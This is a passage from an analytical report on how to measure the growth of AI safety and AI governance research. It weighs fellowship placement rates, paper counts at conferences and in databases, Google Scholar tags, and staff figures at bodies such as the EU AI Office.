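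A head count also depends on when it is taken. OpenAI is running a pilot safety fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). A count in December could include its fellows, but one in March would include only those who had stayed in the field.

Adding up the intakes of different programmes counts some people more than once. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. He found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About a third of the fellows at Talos, a governance programme, had done so.

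### How many fellows stay

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. He called this result directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as safety work. He also found only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

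MATS gives the same figure, 80%, for its alumni who graduated before 2025. Such figures can depend heavily on who replies. In a detailed 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, or 46% of them. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned) and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share of alumni working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply worked in it, to 90%, if all of them did.

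The 29% also matter for McAleese's count. Independent researchers don't appear on a list of employers, and his 2025 list no longer has a row for them, so many recent MATS graduates could have been doing the work he wanted to count without being included in his total.

Even a reliable placement rate would not show how much a programme had enlarged the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, examined 17 programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. She argued that a placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well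 have entered the field without the programme.

Kidd answered that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner, and not only to recruit people who would never have entered the field otherwise. This is a reasonable aim, but a programme that brings forward a researcher's first job by a year raises the head count only for that year.

Thomas-Walters proposed following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. Programmes already score applications, and applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably very similar, so a difference in how many work in safety 18 months later would be largely due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison, so she suggested that programmes pool their data. The results would apply only to borderline candidates, and an organiser of another training programme objected that the programme's value lies mainly in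 its top few participants.

Thomas-Walters also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80% of them were new to the field and stayed, they would add at least 1,600 researchers in a year to a field that McAleese had put at about 600. Nothing in the hiring data suggests such growth. The estimate probably includes many short or part-time programmes and people who attend several, although McAleese's total may also be too low.

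Fellowships run by employers are a more direct route into jobs. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, more than 40% of fellows in the first cohort joined Anthropic full time. The fellowship was in effect a four-month trial at the company, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens to fellows elsewhere.

### Vacancies

Job advertisements measure what employers want at a given moment. A vacancy can be for a new post or a replacement, and an employer that cannot fill a post may advertise it repeatedly. Job boards also mix research with other work. Nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board have asked for information security skills, and many of those jobs involve protecting the company's systems rather than studying its models.

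Thomas-Walters said it would be more informative to know how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and how many people apply for each hire. She had not seen public tests using any of these measures.

The best available evidence comes from interviews. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described employers as extremely selective. The study also found that AI was making employers more selective, because automation raised the standard human researchers had to meet. This selectivity could explain why applications have grown so much faster than the number of researchers. It also means vacancies could rise while hiring stalls. For example, a team that needs one senior researcher to supervise four juniors may advertise the senior post for months and hire nobody.

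### Departures and closures

McAleese recorded the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the NYU group as closing in 2024, the only closures on his technical list. Together they had 25 FTEs, about 4% of that year's total. Most of those researchers may have moved to other safety jobs, in which case the field lost few people. MIRI changed its purpose rather than closing, and it appears on McAleese's non-technical list with five people working on advocacy.

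Hardly anyone has measured how many people leave safety research. In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, one respondent (1.4%) had moved to AI capabilities research, and two more reported the same after the analysis was complete. Alumni who had left safety were probably less likely to answer. It is also unclear whether all three had left, since one described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

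The number of recruits the field needs depends on how many people leave. To grow by 25% in a year, a field of 604 FTEs needs 151 recruits if nobody leaves and about 211 if one in ten leaves.

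## Counting papers

Paper counts can include the academics and independent researchers whom McAleese's list of employers mostly misses. Their growth rates also vary far more than those of the head counts. In ETO's broad count, safety articles grew by about 33% a year, slightly faster than McAleese's direct rate of 26% to 30% for researchers. At three leading machine-learning conferences, the number of safety papers roughly doubled every year. ETO also put safety at about 2% of AI research in two successive releases, while the share at the conferences rose about 25-fold. Most of the variation comes from which papers each count includes, which years it covers and how few papers it starts with.

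### The first counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to count AI safety papers in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for eleven subjects, from value alignment to privacy, and adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that research had increased significantly since 2015 and that interpretability contributed the most to the increase.

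Their sampling tested how many results were relevant, but not how many relevant papers the searches missed. The results also included much research on older machine learning. Decision trees were a keyword in 1,017 papers and fuzzy systems in 929, so many of the papers probably explained much simpler systems than the ones safety researchers now study. Juric and colleagues warned that growth in the number of journals and conferences could account for some of the increase.

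*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 707 alignment papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Output grew by at least 82% a year, from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. But the Forum only opened in 2018, and before then some of its posts would have appeared on personal blogs or not at all.

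The arXiv half of Kirchner and colleagues' data at first showed a sharp fall in papers after 2019. They suspected that their method was the cause, because they had extended by hand a collection that someone else compiled in 2020. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from other papers that the alignment papers cited, and ran it on cs.AI, arXiv's main AI section. It flagged 4,621 papers, and the data then showed a steep rise.

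The fall was almost certainly false, but the rise is not very reliable either. Given one alignment paper and one cited paper, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher 75% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It added more than six papers for every one in the original collection. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review from 2025, also found that publications had grown since 2016, so the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

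### ETO's totals and the 2% share

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. ETO's next release reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Both figures equal compound growth of 33% a year.

The unchanged 2% makes it sound as if safety only kept pace with the rest of AI. But each figure is an average over six years, and the two periods have five of those years in common. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives the total needed to check what happened within the first period. AI articles of all kinds came to about 1.2 million and grew by 121%, or 17% a year. Safety's share therefore grew by a factor of:

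4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88

The share grew by 88% in five years, or 13% a year. If both totals grew steadily, ETO's rounded figures imply that it rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022.

Safety's share of AI papers also varies widely by country. The news site Semafor, which had early access to ETO's results, reported that safety made up 5% of American authors' AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1% of Chinese authors'. If China produces a growing share of the world's AI papers, safety's global share can stay flat even while it rises in both countries.

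ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* updated the data to cover 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. It also lists nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share was therefore about 2.8%, up from 2.5% for 2017 to 2022, calculated the same way from rounded totals.

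That difference deserves little weight because ETO has revised its data between releases. In the first release, about 12,000 articles (40% of 30,000) had American authors. The newest release has slightly fewer for a period two years later, even though it shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations, which may explain the discrepancy. Growth rates are more reliable when the start and end figures come from the same release.

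In the newest release, growth varies greatly by country. American output rose by 11% a year, Chinese output by 36% and Indian output by 74%. If American and Chinese output grew steadily, American authors went from roughly 1,500 safety articles in 2019 to about 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese authors went from roughly 460 to about 2,100.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

A much narrower count, published in 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class, which was for work on misalignment and the most advanced systems.

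| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The last row understates the latest rise because it leaves out NeurIPS, which accepted 43% of the three conferences' papers in 2025, according to figures from Silva and Oduro. Safety papers make up a similar share at each conference, so ICLR and ICML together probably had about 425 safety papers in 2025. They had 999 in 2026, more than twice as many.

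Silva and Oduro counted safety papers at ten conferences, including these three, and found 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The two counts agree well, and in both the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. But both use DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes and subject headings, so they probably share many errors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

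Here are the growth rates from all of these counts:

| Count | Growth in papers, per year | Growth in share, per year |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017 to 2022 | 33% | 13% |
| Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | 96% | 58% |
| Three conferences, 2019 to 2025 | 109% | 62% |
| Three conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 96% | 54% |
| Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 107% | 67% |

### Why one share barely moved and the other rose 25-fold

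The 25-fold rise depends heavily on the nine papers from 2019. If the model had missed another nine that year, the rise would be about 12-fold and the annual growth in share would fall from 58% to 43%. The share doubled between 2019 and 2020, when the conferences accepted 17 more safety papers. It doubled again by 2023 and grew 5.5-fold from 2023 to 2026. Only the last increase involves hundreds of papers, and most of it falls after ETO's first two periods.

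ETO's definition also includes fairness, explainability and robustness, which already had large literatures in 2017. A broad count therefore starts from a higher base, which makes a large multiple harder to reach. The conference counts lean towards research on large language models, which hardly existed in 2019. ETO found that articles on such models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024, or 58% a year, and a count centred on them will include some of that growth. The conference counts rose even faster, so growth in language-model research can't be the whole explanation.

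The counts also draw on different venues. ETO divides by every English-language AI article it can find, and about 10% of those are on medicine, where few authors have much reason to study misalignment. The three conferences attract people who build and study AI models, and a new topic can spread quickly among them.

Silva and Oduro filtered their papers twice, which shows how sensitive the growth rate is to what counts as a safety paper. The first pass kept 3,172 papers. The second dropped those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182. They report that the stricter share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the looser one every year, and conclude that the lenient first pass did not create the trend.

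That is true of the trend's direction, but a constant gap matters far more when the stricter share is 0.5% than when it is 6.4%. Adding the gap back gives a looser share of roughly 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and 8% in 2025. The looser share therefore grew three- or fourfold, or about 30% a year, while the stricter share grew thirteenfold, or 67% a year. Removing the judgement about side notes thus more than halves the growth rate, and that judgement is also the least reliable label in the study.

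It is fair to say that safety's share of papers at the main conferences rose considerably, mostly after 2023, but the "twenty-five-fold" figure is much less certain. ETO's figures support a slower rise in safety's share of AI research as a whole, but they stop before the conferences' two most productive years.

### What the papers are about

In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness (robustness to hostile inputs) was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and is now the largest subject overall. The next table compares the totals from this count with Silva and Oduro's for ten conferences.

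| Subject | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that people struggle to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | 11 |
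| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including other subjects | 2,328 | 2,182 |

The early history looks different in Silva and Oduro's data, where interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% by 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models grew. They excluded robustness research on narrow image models, which probably removed much of the leading subject in the other count. There were only 26 or 34 safety papers in 2020, so classifying a few differently can change which subject comes first.

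Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 18% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2020 to under 1% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences went from about six to about eight, but their share fell because almost every other safety topic grew.

Few conference papers deal with control and dangerous-capability tests, but the table is a poor guide to how much of this work exists. Two testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, have 81 people on McAleese's 2025 list, or 13% of his total. Organisations like these can publish a report as soon as they finish a test, and they need conferences less than doctoral students do.

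### Who stands behind them

For the three-conference count, the compilers also searched the full text of safety papers for connections to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked for the listed names in the authors' affiliations and the acknowledgements, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. The number of papers with a tracked link rose 30-fold, while the number without one rose 200-fold, from four to 804.

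Five out of nine papers is an unreliable baseline, because one more or one fewer with a tracked link would change the share by 11 percentage points. The totals are a better baseline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a tracked link, or about 450 of 1,350 without 2026, which is a third. The share in 2026 was roughly half that.

The known gaps in the data could not explain all of the fall. The compilers estimated that they missed around 10% of affiliations, and they could not retrieve 45 of the 2026 papers. Even if they had found the missing affiliations for 2026 and all 45 papers had a link too, the share would be only about 21%. A more serious possibility is that their list leaves out newer groups, which would make recent papers look more independent than they are.

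The fall helps reconcile these counts with McAleese's. Between 2022 and 2025, his total for researchers slightly more than doubled, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. If the organisations on his list had written all of them, their output per researcher would have risen sevenfold. It is much more likely that most of the additional papers came from people he did not count, though some listed researchers may also have started submitting to conferences more often.

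The ranking of tracked organisations depends on how one assigns credit. MATS comes first with 48 papers when each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The compilers say they were more generous to Mila than to companies. When every paper with at least one affiliated author counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

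### What paper counts miss

Paper counts most obviously omit writing that never becomes a paper. Kirchner and colleagues found three times as many Alignment Forum posts as arXiv papers. Posts range from major results to passing thoughts, so adding them to the paper count would not give a sensible total. But leaving them out undercounts some subjects more than others. Kirchner and colleagues found that theory and governance tended to appear on the Forum, and applied work on arXiv.

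A few prolific writers can distort forum counts. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154 of the 988 articles in the theoretical group that Kirchner and colleagues called alignment foundations. If someone that prolific changes jobs or loses interest, the subfield appears to shrink.

Company research is harder to count because some of it is never made public. Semafor reported that large technology companies published fewer papers after ChatGPT's release and kept most breakthroughs to themselves. The three-conference count links only 51 papers to Anthropic, which is few for a company that McAleese estimated had 40 technical safety staff in 2025. Anthropic also publishes some of its interpretability research on a separate public website, which a conference count doesn't include.

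If companies become more secretive while universities publish more, paper counts will give a false picture of where the field is growing. The field could even appear to be moving out of companies when they had only stopped reporting their work.

### What inflates them

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or 26% a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the rise. At the three conferences in the narrower count, total acceptances rose 4.4-fold between 2019 and 2026, and the share of them that were safety papers rose 25-fold. Multiplied together, these give the 111-fold rise in safety papers. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences grew mostly because people submitted more papers.

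Using shares removes this kind of inflation only if classifiers make few mistakes. This is a particular worry for arXiv, whose cs.AI section grew by 47% a year between January 2022 and November 2025, according to *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026). At a constant error rate, a classifier's false positives would have grown just as fast. Kirchner and colleagues drew their additional papers from this section.

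There is still no well-tested yearly series of safety papers on arXiv, though the compilers of the three-conference count have an experimental one. Another recent database started with about 350 safety papers, added papers that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Anthropic's Claude models confidently classed as safety. It holds close to 4,000 papers published since 2020. But earlier papers had fewer of the original 350 available to cite, so this method finds later papers more easily and would exaggerate growth.

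AI tools have also made papers quicker to write. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes a surge in computer science surveys, which review existing research, on arXiv. Their growth sped up around 2022 or 2023. The paper uses software that looks for AI-written text, and it also counts people who submitted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. It finds that the number of these people rises every year. ETO counts review papers as research, so surveys about safety can raise its totals without adding new results.

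Contaldi looked for sudden changes in the number of submissions instead of using detection software, which he considers unreliable. He found one between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks on their own. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend. In mathematics, submissions in September 2026 were about double those of a year before. He wrote his own paper with such a model, going from first question to full draft in under four hours, and estimated the same work would normally have taken at least a week.

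He concluded that publication counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable before and after late 2025. His data don't directly support extending this conclusion to AI safety, because papers in cs.AI ran slightly below their trend in 2026 and showed no break. The section was already growing by 47% a year, which could hide an increase caused by AI tools, or AI researchers may have adopted the tools more gradually.

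Safety research may be vulnerable. Contaldi found the largest increases in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk, and smaller ones where they need experiments or observations. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements and about 1% study people. An AI agent could plausibly run many of those experiments from start to finish. If it can do so more easily for safety than for other AI research, safety's share of AI papers will rise along with its total, and dividing by all AI papers will not correct for the increase.

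Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new papers a month, which could also affect counts after September. Contaldi saw no drop in total submissions in the first three weeks and expects the effect to be modest, because most of the growth in mathematics came from additional authors and only a small part from people submitting many papers each.

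## Counting AI governance research

Almost none of the papers at the main machine-learning conferences are about governance. The three-conference count includes 26 papers on policy and governance over eight years, about 1% of its safety papers. Governance researchers have little reason to submit work to these conferences. They write reports for think tanks, articles for law reviews and advice for governments, and no single database covers all three.

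Counting staff is no easier, because one organisation may employ people who study regulation, people who campaign for it and people who enforce it. McAleese put all of them in a single "non-technical" category, which grew 5.7-fold from 86 FTEs in 2022 to 489 in 2025, or 78% a year. However, about two-thirds of the increase comes from new government bodies and campaign groups, and from organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from his first list.

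### Comparing the two lists

McAleese built these lists in the same way as his technical ones. A row-by-row comparison gives the following split.

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 organisations on both lists | 76 | 166 | +90 |
| 13 organisations that existed by 2022 but first appear in 2025 | 0 | 128 | +128 |
| 20 organisations dated 2023 or later | 0 | 195 | +195 |
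| "Other" | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 86 | 489 | +403 |

The 12 organisations on both lists grew 2.2-fold, or 30% a year, far less than 5.7-fold. This is the only like-for-like comparison possible with the lists, but it leaves out new organisations, so it probably understates the growth of the whole field.

The 13 older organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs each. Both were well established by 2022, but McAleese may have left them out then because his definition excluded short-term problems such as AI bias, which both institutes study. If so, their addition to the list reflects a broader definition rather than new hiring. The last group has a similar but smaller problem. It includes MIRI, which is much older, because McAleese dated its advocacy work to 2024.

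He also changed whom he counted. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* counted researchers, and he removed two organisations after a reader pointed out that they had no full-time research staff in this area. The 2025 list includes 20 FTEs at Pause AI, which campaigns for governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Most of those 20 would not have counted under the earlier rule.

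McAleese estimated that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, had 4 FTEs in 2022 and 25 in 2025. He had found 21 research fellows there in 2022 but used a much lower figure because many of them also worked elsewhere. In 2025 a member of the centre's staff told him that it covered a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to governing transformative AI. The relevant staff may therefore have grown from four to about six. Correcting this one count lowers the growth across the 12 organisations from 2.2-fold to 1.9-fold. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each organisation and could lower this one. The staff member expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, including Ada Lovelace.

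The starting figure is just as uncertain. McAleese's first total for 2022 was 93, but a commenter who checked it row by row thought about 55 was more accurate. McAleese accepted some of the corrections but doubled his estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind, and ended at 86. His range was 41 to 203. Growth to 489 would be 8.9-fold from 55 and 2.4-fold from 203.

These figures show little about growth before 2022. McAleese extends his curve back to 2010 by assuming constant staff sizes, as he does in his technical curve, so it includes 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, when the centre's annual report listed five full-time researchers. Combining that report with McAleese's two estimates gives a rough series for GovAI of 5 in 2018, 10 in 2022 and 40 in 2025, which is growth of 35% a year if the last figure consists mostly of researchers.

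### Researchers, officials and campaigners

McAleese gave each organisation on the 2025 list a category, such as research, governance or advocacy. "Governance" is the least helpful of these because it covers both GovAI, which does research, and the European AI Office, which enforces a law. The next table regroups the organisations by kind of employer and uses the same groups for 2022.

| | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
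|---|---|---|
| Research and policy institutes | 52 | 299 |
| EU, UK and US government bodies | 0 | 85 |
| AI companies | 20 | 20 |
| Campaign, watchdog and whistleblower groups | 4 | 85 |
| "Other" | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 86 | 489 |

In 2022 nearly everyone on the list worked at an institute or a company, but by 2025 more than a third worked for a government or a campaign. The shift is sharpest among the 20 newest organisations, where government bodies and campaign and watchdog groups account for 137 of the 195 FTEs. Most of the new organisations on the technical list, by contrast, do research or test models.

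The groups are approximate. McAleese labelled Open Philanthropy as research, so its 15 FTEs are counted under institutes, although it mainly gives grants. He labelled the AI Futures Project as advocacy, so it is counted under campaigns, although it publishes detailed forecasts. Institutes also employ managers and communications staff, so 299 is better read as an upper estimate of their researchers than as a count.

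The estimated growth of the institutes depends mainly on how large the older, newly listed organisations already were in 2022. This table shows the growth under three assumptions about that size, excluding the "Other" row.

| Size of the older organisations in 2022 | Annual growth, whole list | Annual growth, institutes only |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant staff | 86% | 79% |
| Half their 2025 size | 52% | 42% |
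| Their 2025 size | 34% | 24% |

The top row is implausible because several of these organisations had been running for years. A rate between 24% and 42% is more reasonable for the institutes. The same three assumptions gave 45%, 31% and 21% for technical organisations, so governance research seems to have grown at least as fast as technical research, and possibly faster. The evidence that it grew faster is weak, because correcting the data for the Leverhulme Centre alone lowers the bottom figure from 24% to 21%, the same as for technical organisations.

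The company row is almost certainly wrong. McAleese put OpenAI and DeepMind at ten FTEs each in both years. In 2022 he gave each a range of 1 to 20 and marked his confidence as low. The non-technical list has no row for Anthropic. After a reader objected, he said he would add more companies. Until someone adds them, the lists cannot show whether governance work inside AI companies has grown.

### Profiles on Google Scholar

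Researchers can tag their Google Scholar profiles with their interests. McAleese found about 45 profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. The number grew by at least 88% a year, faster than even the uncorrected staff count.

The tag's one advantage is that it covers people at universities and institutes that any list of safety organisations would leave out. A reader of the 2025 count commented that social scientists had by then produced a "gigantic literature" on AI governance, much of it outside the places McAleese had searched.

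But people can easily relabel their work as AI governance, since adding a tag takes a few seconds. They also have little reason to delete old tags, so the number of people with the tag can keep rising even after some have moved to other subjects. And someone who has written a single article about AI governance can have the same tag as someone who studies it full time.

In 2022 McAleese checked the profiles against his list of organisations, found about eight researchers who worked elsewhere, and used them to set the "Other" row at 10. The 2025 list has no "Other" row. Repeating the check on the 300 newer profiles would be an easy way to find out how much governance research happens outside the organisations he knows about.

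### Papers in law, policy and education

Published counts of governance papers range from about 200 to more than 11,000, depending on the search terms. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports a broad search of the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, in October 2024. The search found over 220,000 publications on AI, of which about 6,000 also mentioned governance or regulation. That would make governance about 2.7% of AI research, close to the share ETO found for technical safety.

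The 6,000 include a lot of other work. Kim and colleagues narrowed the search to the kinds of AI system that the EU's AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, such as systems that score students or manage workers, and got 1,048 results. They read the titles and abstracts, rejected 490 as barely relevant, and had 510 papers left after removing duplicates.

Even these 510 papers cover a mix of subjects. The largest topic was education, with 186 papers before duplicates were removed. Two of the common keywords were "self-regulation" and "self-regulated learning", which in education research describe students managing their own studying. The search for "regulation" evidently picked up papers on how chatbots help students learn, and some passed the screening because Kim and colleagues checked whether a paper was about the right kind of AI system. Education papers rose from 37 in 2023 to 95 in the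 first ten months of 2024, so some of the apparent growth in governance research is growth in research on ChatGPT in classrooms.

The papers were also spread across many journals. *Sustainability* published the most, with 14, followed by *Computer Law & Security Review* with 12. The top 14 journals, which include titles in public health and educational technology, account for only 87 of the 510 papers. Choosing a few leading venues and reading everything they accept works for technical research, but it would miss most of this literature.

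A narrower search avoids some of these problems and creates others. In *AI spring and its regulation discourse* (2026), Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica required each paper to mention AI, a legal concept such as liability, a public-governance term, and an institution or legal framework such as the OECD or the EU AI Act. They found 209 papers in the Web of Science, with these yearly totals:

| Year | Papers |
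|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 18 |
| 2022 | 19 |
| 2023 | 26 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025 | 86 |

The annual growth rate is 62% from 2018 and 57% from 2020, so the tiny starting figure affects it less than it might have. The search terms are a bigger concern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act only in April 2021, so no earlier paper could have matched that term. A 2019 paper about liability for automated decisions would be missing unless it also named an institution such as the EU or the OECD, while a 2025 paper making the same argument would very probably mention the Act. The search therefore almost certainly finds a larger share of the field than it did in earlier years, which exaggerates growth. Debelak and colleagues acknowledge that their terms favour European and other Western research, but they don't acknowledge this effect on the trend.

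Debelak and colleagues also ran the search in Scopus, a rival database, and concluded that the results matched those from the Web of Science. Both databases show a sharp rise after 2022, but the rise is much larger in Scopus. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers per year rose from 26 to 86 in the Web of Science (3.3-fold) and from 16 to 162 in Scopus (tenfold). The researchers attribute the difference to Scopus's wider coverage of conference proceedings and regional journals. The Scopus total of 298 is also inconsistent with the yearly figures, which are at most four papers a year up to 2022 and add up to no more than 273.

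Other searches give different totals. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance* covers 263 English-language journal articles in Scopus from 2021 to 2025. A search with looser terms found 11,309 articles in the Web of Science for 2015 to 2025. Another search found 6,905 English-language publications on AI governance in the Web of Science and 3,026 more in CNKI, a Chinese database, so a count from Western databases alone would have missed almost a third of them.

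The next table sets the main series side by side.

| Measure | Period | Change | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, both lists in full | 2022 to 2025 | 86 to 489 | 78% |
| Staff, 12 organisations on both lists | 2022 to 2025 | 76 to 166 | 30% |
| Google Scholar profiles | 2022 to 2025 | 45 to over 300 | at least 88% |
| Papers, Web of Science | 2022 to 2025 | 19 to 86 | 65% |
| Papers, Scopus | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 162 | 218% |

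The lowest rate, 30%, comes from the only row that follows the same organisations over time. The other rows add new people or papers as the phrase "AI governance" spreads. Some of those people are new to the subject, so 30% may be too low for the wider academic field, but none of these series separates them from people who already worked on the subject and started calling it "AI governance".

These databases also miss much of the work of the main governance centres, which publish many of their reports themselves. While preparing his 2022 list, McAleese counted more than 20 publications that year from Georgetown's CSET and judged that only about half were about AI governance. A yearly tally of this kind for CSET, GovAI and a dozen similar centres would measure output better than any of the journal searches. It would need a rule for length, since otherwise a two-page comment on a draft law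 would count as much as a book-length report.

### Government staff

Governments have become major employers in this area, and their staff counts are unusually easy to misread. The best-documented case is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. McAleese listed it at 50 full-time equivalents in 2025, the largest entry on his non-technical list.

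Two weeks before the EU's AI Office opened in June 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would open with over 140 staff. A year after the launch, *The European AI Office*, on the official EU website data.europa.eu, put the team at more than 100. The European Commission's own description of the office later gave more than 125, as did Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which added that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, finally confirmed a figure above 140 in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

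Announcements of planned staff, like vacancies, are poor starting figures for measuring growth. The later figures suggest that the office grew by roughly 40% after its first year, but a comparison starting from the 2024 announcement would show no growth.

Most of the office's 140 staff do not work on safety. The office has six units, including ones that promote AI in robotics, health and industry, and its staff include economists and administrative assistants. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report of about 40. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure of 71 for the AI safety unit and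 the regulation and compliance unit.

A count of governance staff in 2026 could therefore include about 40, 71 or more than 140 people from the office, depending on which reasonable definition is used. McAleese's figure of 50 was more than the number of people in the safety unit a year later. Replacing his 50 with 140 would raise his total from 489 to 579, and leaving out regulators would lower it to 439.

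Planned posts could also be double counted. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported about 40 extra positions in the two regulatory units during 2027. These may well be the same posts, so it would be a mistake to add 78 people to the existing staff count.

Few of the safety unit's staff would count as governance researchers, if the term means people who study which rules and institutions would work. Virkkunen said that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from companies, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Reading a company's risk report to check that it complies with the law is enforcement. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is closer to research, but it is technical research.

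McAleese's list has only single estimates for the United Kingdom and the United States. He put 25 governance FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, in addition to the 50 on his technical list, and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both bodies date from 2023, so they were not in the 2022 count. Three government decisions, which created these two bodies and the European office, account for 85 of the 403 added FTEs, more than a fifth of the increase.

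### AI governance jobs in ordinary companies

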